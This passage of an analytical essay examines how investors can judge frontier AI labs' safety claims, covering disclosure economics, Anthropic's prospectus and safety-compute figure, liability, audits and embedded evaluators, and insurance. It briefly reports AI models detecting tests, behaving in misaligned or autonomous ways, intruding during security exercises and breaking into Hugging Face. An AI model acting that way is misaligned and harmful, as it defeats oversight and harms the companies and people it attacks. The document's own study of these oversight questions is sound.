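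In Li's model, companies borrow only once. In earlier models, where the two sides expect to deal with each other again, hidden commitment does affect the contract, and Li suggests that the continuing relationship may be why. Li's result may therefore be too pessimistic for frontier labs, which raise money repeatedly.

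## What labs disclose, and when it is believed

A lab could also publish evidence of its safety work. Economic theory gives strong reason to expect that careful labs will do this without pressure, and that investors will learn the truth even about labs that stay silent.

### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both consider a seller who can hide evidence but can't fake it. Suppose three labs have accident risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and are therefore worth 90, 80 and 70. Each knows its own risk and can prove it for free. If all three stay silent, investors pay the average of 80 for each, so the safest lab publishes its evidence and gets 90. The other two are then worth 75 on average, so the middle lab gains 5 by publishing too.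 Investors can then infer that the silent lab is the riskiest, and they pay 70 for it.

The argument depends on investors being suspicious enough of labs that disclose nothing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of suspicion in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), an experiment in which one player could reveal a secret number or keep quiet, and did better if the other player guessed high. Players who saw no number guessed too high on average, so players with low numbers often did better by hiding them. Professional investors are probably warier than the people in the experiment, but they have much less practice judging safety evidence than sales figures.

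Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of publishing. Suppose publishing costs each lab 6, because rivals learn from what it reveals. The best lab, worth 90, still publishes and is left with 84. The middle lab would be left with 74 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 75. Investors then pay 75 for both the lab worth 80 and the lab worth 70. If publishing cost more than 15, even the best lab would stay silent.

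AI labs have real reasons to withhold information. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, but then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers speed up, which would make the risks worse. A lab that worries about those risks has more reason to redact than one that worries only about profit. Some secrecy may therefore come from concern for safety, although a careless lab can give the same explanation.

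In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considers investors who don't know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose there are six labs, two each worth 90, 80 and 70, and one lab in each pair has never measured its risk well enough to prove anything. The labs with evidence that they are worth 90 and 80 publish it. The lab with evidence that it is worth 70 stays silent, and investors can't distinguish it from the three labs that have no evidence. They value each silent lab at the average of the four, (3 × 80 + 70) / 4 = 77.5, so the lab with the bad result gains 7.5 by hiding it. Investors can prevent this if they find out which tests a lab has run, because a lab that has run a test can't pretend to have no result.

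This works only if investors can check the evidence. Otherwise, all three labs would claim to be worth 90, investors would ignore the claims, and the best lab would be valued at 80 whatever it said.

### A figure from one week in July

In September 2026, five weeks before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic published a rough estimate of how much of its research compute goes to safety, which the prospectus does not say. The estimate is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the research AI does itself and how well the company oversees its AI agents. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that, in a sample week, safety received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and about 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out itself.

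Journalists soon misreported these figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* said that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity than safety research. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reported that 6% of Anthropic's computing power went to safety, without mentioning that the figure covered only research compute.

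The differences matter when an investor converts the percentage into dollars. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so 6% of that would be about $350 million if the week was typical. An investor who took 6% of Anthropic's total compute spending instead would get about $540 million, and 12% of that total would be almost $1.1 billion.

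The week may not have been typical. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, dates it to 13–20 July. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute a week for safety, out of a research total of 100 during a large training run and 60 between runs. Its safety share rises from 6% to 10% when the run ends, although its safety work hasn't changed. A lab that could choose the sample week would choose one between runs.

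Anthropic seems to have defined safety work strictly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Suppose another lab uses 6% of its research compute purely for safety and 30% for work that helps both equally. It could report 6% under Anthropic's rule, or 36% if it counted the shared work as safety.

If Grossman and Milgrom's argument applied here, other labs would have rushed to publish their own shares, and investors would assume that any lab that didn't was below 6%. None of the reports on Anthropic's figure mentions a comparable one from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Those companies may have lower shares, may never have measured them, or may expect a number like 6% to cause them trouble. Many people would think it shockingly low, while an investor who thinks safety work slows growth might think it too high. The theory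 assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, but investors disagree about that.

Anthropic has shown that it can measure the share, so it can no longer claim that measurement is too difficult. If it stopped publishing the figure, investors would have good reason to suspect that the share had fallen.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A prospectus is a more promising place to look for safety figures than a blog post, because false statements in it carry heavier legal penalties. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. It doesn't appear to give a safety budget, the number of safety staff or the share of compute used for safety, although Anthropic refers on the cover page to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Business Today, describing an earlier draft, reports that the company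 called the returns on its safety investment unclear.

The amendments added a great deal of other information, but investors still cannot find out what Anthropic spent on safety last quarter. Augment found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in every draft until 2 November, when Anthropic filled it in. The company also added its third-quarter results, since its June accounts would have become too old to use by 13 November. Its spending commitments, including what it owes for compute, extend to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

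US accounting rules explain most of this, because they require a company to report its total research and development costs but not what the research was for. SpaceX's investors have an even harder task, because they buy xAI together with rockets and satellites. If xAI halved its safety work, the change would be very hard to find in the group's accounts.

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and faced similar rules. Zhipu reported research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, some seven times its revenue, with roughly 70% going to computing services. Investors can see what the money bought, but they can't separate experiments on controlling a model from experiments on making it write better code. MiniMax also reported its research spending as a total. Four developers with very different owners and regulators therefore left much the same gap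 in their disclosures, so investors can infer little from it about how careful any of them is.

### When a false statement costs money

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important falsehood or is misleading because of what it leaves out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can also be liable, unless they show they investigated properly. For statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview, investors generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

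Suppose the insiders of the example lab sell 70% of it and state in the prospectus that they have done the safety work. If investors believe them, the sale brings in 63 whether or not the statement is true. Honest insiders also keep a stake worth 27 but have spent 8 on the safety work, which leaves them with 82. Dishonest insiders keep a stake worth only 21 but skip that expense, which leaves them with 84. To deter lying, legal penalties must therefore cost a liar more than 2 on average.

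Investors usually sue after the share price has fallen, which in this example means after an accident. A lab that skipped the work has an accident 30% of the time. If investors can prove the lie after half of these accidents, liars pay only 15% of the time, so the payment has to be more than 13.3 to deter lying. That is nearly all of the 14 that investors overpaid. The accident has left the company worth nothing, so the insiders would have to pay with their own money. The threat would hardly deter them if the banks or an insurer paid for them. After a smaller accident the company could pay, but much of the cost would fall on its current shareholders, who may include the people it deceived.

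US authorities have punished several companies for exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app completed purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. An investigator can establish fairly easily whether a person or a program filled in a form, but whether a company tested a model thoroughly is much more open to dispute.

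A closer precedent is Boeing, which paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The SEC relied on an internal review that had found a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software while Boeing was publicly calling the plane as safe as any that had ever flown. A lab that never carried out such a review would leave less evidence for a regulator to find. Liability can therefore discourage a careless lab from looking for problems as well as from lying about them.

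A false statement also has to be important to a reasonable investor before anyone can win damages for it. A lab that overstated its safety compute could argue that the true amount was tiny beside its other costs and that no investor cared. Anthropic would find this harder to argue than most labs, because Business Today quotes it as believing that AI companies share a duty to build safe systems and "that the market will reward it". This amounts to telling investors that safety affects the value of their shares.

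A lab usually takes little legal risk by not publishing a safety figure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes some other statement misleading. A lab that does publish a figure can be sued over how it defined "safety". In Verrecchia's terms, the law makes disclosure both more believable and more costly, so investors may see fewer figures but trust them more.

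### Warnings that fit every lab

The longest discussion of danger in Anthropic's prospectus is its list of risk factors, which runs to more than 90 pages. Hindustan Times (2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. The Greek business outlet newmoney, in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, reports a warning that competition, fast growth or the loss of senior staff could draw Anthropic away from its mission and damage its culture.

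An article on the website The State of AI argues that investors should take the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus more seriously than the company's earlier public statements. Talk of existential risk used to help Anthropic stand out from its competitors, whereas the company is legally responsible for what it says in a prospectus. But companies mostly get sued for warning too little. If a company warns of something that never happens, nobody sues, and if it does happen, the warning is a defence. Careful and careless labs therefore both have every reason to warn of as much as possible. International Business Times Australia quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An investor who thought a lab had a 50% chance of being careful should still think so after reading such a warning.

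*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that share prices reflected this. An investor can therefore learn something about the dangers of Anthropic's business from its risk factors, but much less about how hard the company works to reduce them. The New Republic (2026) leaves open whether the warnings are candid or boilerplate. The warning about safeguards weakening Anthropic's position against competitors would apply to any lab that had safeguards, however few.

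Statements about the past are more useful. A company can't safely describe something as a mere possibility after it has happened. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who alleged that it kept describing privacy failures as a possible risk after discovering one in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's prospectus describes several specific past events, including the intrusions by its models during security exercises and the month-long delay to a training run. A careless lab could report a similar delay only by actually delaying a run or by telling a lie that many of its employees could contradict.

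### Promises that a lab can rewrite

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that was to use it. Both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Later that month, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with it, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute and that the team never got near 20%.

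OpenAI's promise was less generous than many people assumed, because it covered 20% of only the compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If that compute was 100 units, the team would get 20 in total, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. Once OpenAI had 1,000 units a year, those 5 would be half a percent. OpenAI could also argue that the four years run until mid-2027 and that safety work by other teams should count. Unless OpenAI publishes a running total of the compute it has provided, outsiders can't tell whether it is on course to keep the promise.

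Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. It made this promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz covers the dispute that followed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among the ways Anthropic had fallen short. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and could raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stayed at the frontier.

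Amodei may be right that a lone pause by Anthropic would achieve little. If less careful labs carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence. But pausing alone would have been a large sacrifice in 2023 too, and the promise impressed people largely for that reason. Anthropic may have hoped then that competitors or governments would soon adopt similar rules, so that it would never have to stop alone. Investors can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's promises to make large sacrifices alone depend on how likely it thinks it is to have to act on them.

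California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some promises harder to break. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations, including materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The fines also give labs a good reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic responded to the law by writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules about models used only inside the company. Amodei also defends this as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is fair, the penalties apply to the weaker document, while the more ambitious policy remains largely voluntary.

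Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) makes a general case for promises that labs expect to change. (Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.) He argues that nobody yet knows how to manage the risks of advanced AI, and that finding out through research alone could take decades. He says labs should therefore treat early commitments like the first version of a product, to be tried out and improved. He suggests that critics look at how often a lab revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, instead of complaining that the first version lacks rigour.

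Revising safety rules often is a good way to learn about risk, but a poor way to convince investors, because a lab could loosen its rules every few months. Investors would learn more from whether each change tightened or loosened the rules, and whether it came just before the old rule would have held the lab back. A lab could keep much of the flexibility Karnofsky wants and still bind itself for a while, for example by applying any looser rule only to models whose training starts at least a year after the change.

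On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. He also said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times. He set no deadline or test, and Anthropic decides when it is confident that a system is safe. A careless lab could therefore keep such a promise by deciding too easily that its systems are safe, and nobody could show in court that it had lied.

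Investors also shouldn't take the promise as a forecast of slower releases. In September Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in. METR's finding that the company is speeding up doesn't contradict either statement, since a lab can develop models quickly and still be confident in each one. Anthropic released two new models earlier in the same month.

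Amodei's better argument doesn't depend on promises. In his reply to Calvin, he listed things Anthropic had done over the past year at a cost to its business, such as strict filters against biological weapons research. Mowshowitz's summary of the list also includes the delayed release of Claude Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. Investors can't be sure of Anthropic's motives, but a later change in policy can't undo its past refusals to sell.

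### A spending table that investors could use

Investors would learn more if labs regularly published a table of their safety spending. Public benefit corporations could include it in the report on their public purpose that Delaware law requires them to give shareholders at least every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in an annual series. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

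The table below proposes six entries and gives an easy way for a careless lab to inflate each one.

| Entry | What would be useful | How a careless lab could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Full-quarter totals for pure safety work, work with both uses, and everything else | Relabel product training as safety work |
| Staff | Hours by project, and departures of senior safety staff | Put a product team under a safety manager |
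| Testing | A list of tests fixed in advance, including any that the model failed or the lab abandoned | Run many easy tests |
| Security | Spending beyond what the lab would need to protect ordinary trade secrets | Include the whole computer-security budget |
| Delays | Days each model waited, with a reason written down before the wait began | Announce an unrealistic date and then miss it |
| Refused revenue | Types of sale refused, with estimated values | Count customers who would never have bought |

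Relabelling is the biggest problem for the compute entry because it costs nothing. A lab of Anthropic's size would have had to waste about $59 million on pointless experiments in the first half of 2026 to raise its safety share by one percentage point, but it could have reported the same increase by reclassifying other work as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of compute on safety and, with limited exceptions, to publish all the code and results from that work. This would discourage relabelling, because a lab that hid product research in the safety budget would be giving it to its competitors. The rule would also give labs a reason to leave out safety work that they can't safely publish, so the reported share might become too low.

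Someone also has to check the total compute from which a lab calculates its safety share. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives outside estimates of how much compute the leading developers have. If a lab reported a safety share of 12% but a total far below such an estimate, investors could ask what it had left out. Outside estimates can't show how a lab divides its compute between research and customers, though, so they would catch only large omissions.

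Anyone can count a lab's published research without the lab's help, but the count can mislead, because a lab can do a great deal of research without publishing it or split one safety result into several papers. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an AI model to estimate from the title of each lab publication how likely it is to be about safety. The post cautions against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an index of papers isn't the same kind of list as the posts on a company's website. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes an older count, by researchers at Georgetown University, in which OpenAI didn't appear as a major contributor to AI research.

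The testing and delay entries are harder to inflate if the lab has to record its plans early. Medical researchers register many drug trials before they know the results, so that companies can't leave out the trials that failed. A lab could similarly give a third party its list of planned tests before it finishes training a model. This would also deal with Dye's problem, since investors would know that the lab had something to report. The list could stay sealed until the model's release, so that it wouldn't help rivals or show the developers which tests to prepare for.

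Part of the security entry would have to stay secret permanently, so investors would need someone they trust to inspect the lab and report only a conclusion.

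## Independent audits, evaluators and insurers

Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a lab's claims without publishing all the evidence behind them. Inspectors already do something similar at chemical factories, where they check for weapons production without revealing the owners' trade secrets. An investor who hears only the auditor's conclusion has to judge how likely a careless lab would be to receive the same conclusion.

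### How much a pass is worth

An audit can lead a lab to do safety work it would otherwise have skipped, as in the earlier example, but suppose here that labs can't change. Suppose also that half of them are careful, and that 90% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones pass an audit. Out of 200 labs, 90 careful and 30 careless ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, an investor who learns that a lab has passed should raise her estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50% to 90/120, or 75%. If 80% of careless labs passed, her estimate would rise only to 90/170, or about 53%.

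At the example lab's values of 90 and 70, investors would pay 85 for a lab that passed the stricter audit, 80.6 for one that passed the lenient audit, and 80 for one with no audit. Careful labs pass both audits equally often, but the lenient one is almost worthless to them because too many careless labs also pass it.

Of the 80 labs that fail the stricter audit, only 10 are careful, so a failure lowers the estimated chance that a lab is careful to 12.5%. A lab that fails will want to hide the result and try again. Suppose a lab can secretly hire three auditors, who judge it independently, and publish only the best result. About 66% of careless labs then get at least one pass, as do nearly all careful ones, so a lab that publishes a pass has only a 60% chance of being careful. Investors can prevent this by asking labs to name their auditors before the work starts and by treating a missing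 report as a failure.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows what an outsider with access can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read both versions and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

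Investors could hardly have sued over the public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about twice" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before the review, investors had only Anthropic's word on both points.

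Outside investors still have to trust METR for much of the assessment. Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR had the right to reveal whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

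Both reports came out on 5 November, before Anthropic listed its shares, so investors could read them before buying. Some buyers may have seen the faster research as good news because they expected it to lead to better products sooner. Neither report was designed to measure how much Anthropic spends on safety.

A comparison would be more useful to an investor choosing between labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions. METR called the exercise, which covered a single month, a pilot.

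### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has done more to keep this promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR's November reports came from an earlier, separate arrangement,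 so they don't show how the new terms work.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Investors should discount a favourable review under those terms, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

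OpenAI signed up four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a nonprofit, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Investors will at least be able to see what OpenAI refused, because Transluce will report its requests and their outcomes.

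Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Investors will therefore learn least about the newest models. However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report. That committee can stop a release, so a bad finding could change what OpenAI does even if investors never hear of it.

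Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

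Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The article also points out that METR will do less at OpenAI than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and gave them valuable questions, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like". Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pledge may still be partly kept.

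OpenAI was under a lot of pressure when it agreed to outside evaluation, so Mowshowitz's statement that nobody was forcing it to is true only in the legal sense. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A careless lab under the same pressure would also have invited some evaluators in. Investors can learn more from the terms each lab accepted than from its decision to accept evaluators, since a lab with something to hide has more reason to resist wide access for evaluators and their freedom to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the better signal by that test, although Anthropic also had a reason to look good, because it had a share sale a month away.

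### What six people can check

Evaluators depend heavily on lab employees' willingness to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe they could be fired for being candid, a careless lab is more likely to pass an audit. Brundage proposes rewards for whistleblowers, like those the SEC pays in fraud cases, including for anyone who reveals that a lab deceptively chose which model to show its auditors.

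A small audit team also has far more to read than it can get through. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but says six people can't audit a frontier lab. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

METR and a researcher from another nonprofit ran into this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Three people had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

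*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Suppose half of labs are careful, and two auditors each pass 90% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones. A lab that passes the first audit has a 75% chance of being careful. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, passing the second audit raises that chance to 90%. If the second auditor relies on tools that make exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 75%, and an investor who thinks it is 90% is worse informed than before the second audit.

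### Judging a lab without a standard

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing AI labs, because the labs don't make standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test may only have learned to do well on that test. An evaluator can therefore give an expert opinion about a lab's risk, but can't certify it as an accountant certifies a balance sheet. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be as public as possible, so that other researchers can work out what the standards ought to be.

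Safety spending would be easier to audit. An accountant with access to a lab's compute records could check whether safety got 6% of research compute in the week Anthropic chose, and whether the next 51 weeks were similar. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably do it too. No terms that the labs and evaluators have published include this check. Anthropic lists compute among the information it considers too commercially sensitive to share in full, but an auditor could confirm the percentage without revealing the total.

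### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. However, METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that labs have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot either. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the lab for future access, which may make it more lenient.

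Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly for its evaluation work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators have published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. US rules forbid a listed company's financial auditor from running a joint business with that company. Anthropic said in its October update that evaluators need to be financially independent of the lab they assess.

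Even a firm as large as Accenture could be influenced by Anthropic's money, because a client that matters little to the whole firm can matter a great deal to the people who handle its account. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work there, together well under 1% of its revenue. But Enron mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled its account. Andersen approved financial statements that hid large debts, and both firms collapsed soon after this came out.

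Credit ratings failed on a much larger scale. Banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated those securities. The US government commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. Most people who weren't selling ratings also misjudged the housing market, so the fees can't explain the whole failure. But a stricter agency would have immediately lost business to its competitors.

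There is good experimental evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

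Labs could pay into a similar fund, which would choose their evaluators at random. But judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and there may be too few qualified evaluators for random selection to make much difference.

### The accord, state laws and ratings

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI counts its four pilots towards it, so the accord has so far supported arrangements that the labs had already promised. Its wording also lets each lab choose its own auditor.

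State laws could make such checks mandatory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Such an audit can most easily examine process, such as whether a lab follows its own published safety rules, so a lab with weak rules could easily pass. Once audits are compulsory, having had one will no longer distinguish a lab from others, and what investors learn will depend on how much of the result they can read. California has a registry of AI auditors to address the problem that almost anyone can claim to be one. A registry can help investors decide whether to trust an auditor, but it contains no findings about labs.

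Ratings keep a lab from choosing its own judge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade labs for its AI Safety Index without asking the labs' permission. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five others, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. The grades and the reasons for them are public. But the panel works mostly from published documents and the labs' answers to a questionnaire, so a lab could score well by writing good policies even if it doesn't follow them.

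| Check | What it mainly examines | What investors get |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Process and outcomes, from inside | Conclusions, with redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Process, on one kind of risk | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Process and outcomes, within an agreed scope | Reports with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Outcomes, by studying the inside of models | Some findings, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
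| White House accord | Process, through safety controls | What the lab and its auditor agree to publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process, most likely | Nothing before 2028 |
| California's registry | The auditors | No findings about labs |
| AI Safety Index | Process, mostly from public documents | Everything, free |

"Outcomes" in the table means how models actually behave, including any incidents. None of these checks is mainly about spending.

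### What an insurer would want to know

An auditor who passes a careless lab may lose some reputation, but an insurer who makes the same mistake loses money. Suppose an insurer promises to pay the victims 40 if the example lab has a serious accident. The lab would be worth nothing after the accident, so the victims would otherwise get nothing. The insurer expects to pay 4 if the lab does its safety work and 12 if it doesn't, so it has good reason to inspect the lab before setting the premium. If the lab publishes the premium, investors can divide it by 40 to get a rough estimate of the accident risk. Real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit, so investors would do better to compare premiums across several labs with similar cover.

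Even a secret premium could make the lab more careful. The safety work would save the company 8 in premiums, and insiders with 30% of the shares would gain 2.4, more than the extra 2 they need to make the work worthwhile. If the insurer charged every lab 8 without inspecting, the work wouldn't lower the premium, and the insiders would skip it.

Insurance can also make a lab less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a different policy pays the lab's owners 50 after an accident, at a premium that doesn't depend on safety. An accident then costs them only 50, so the safety work is worth 3 to the insiders instead of 6.

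Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which he says didn't fund the research.) Insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause, are racing one another, or have overconfident founders. Trout finds all three conditions in frontier AI. He sees less need for insurers where a product harms its buyers, since the company already risks losing them as customers.

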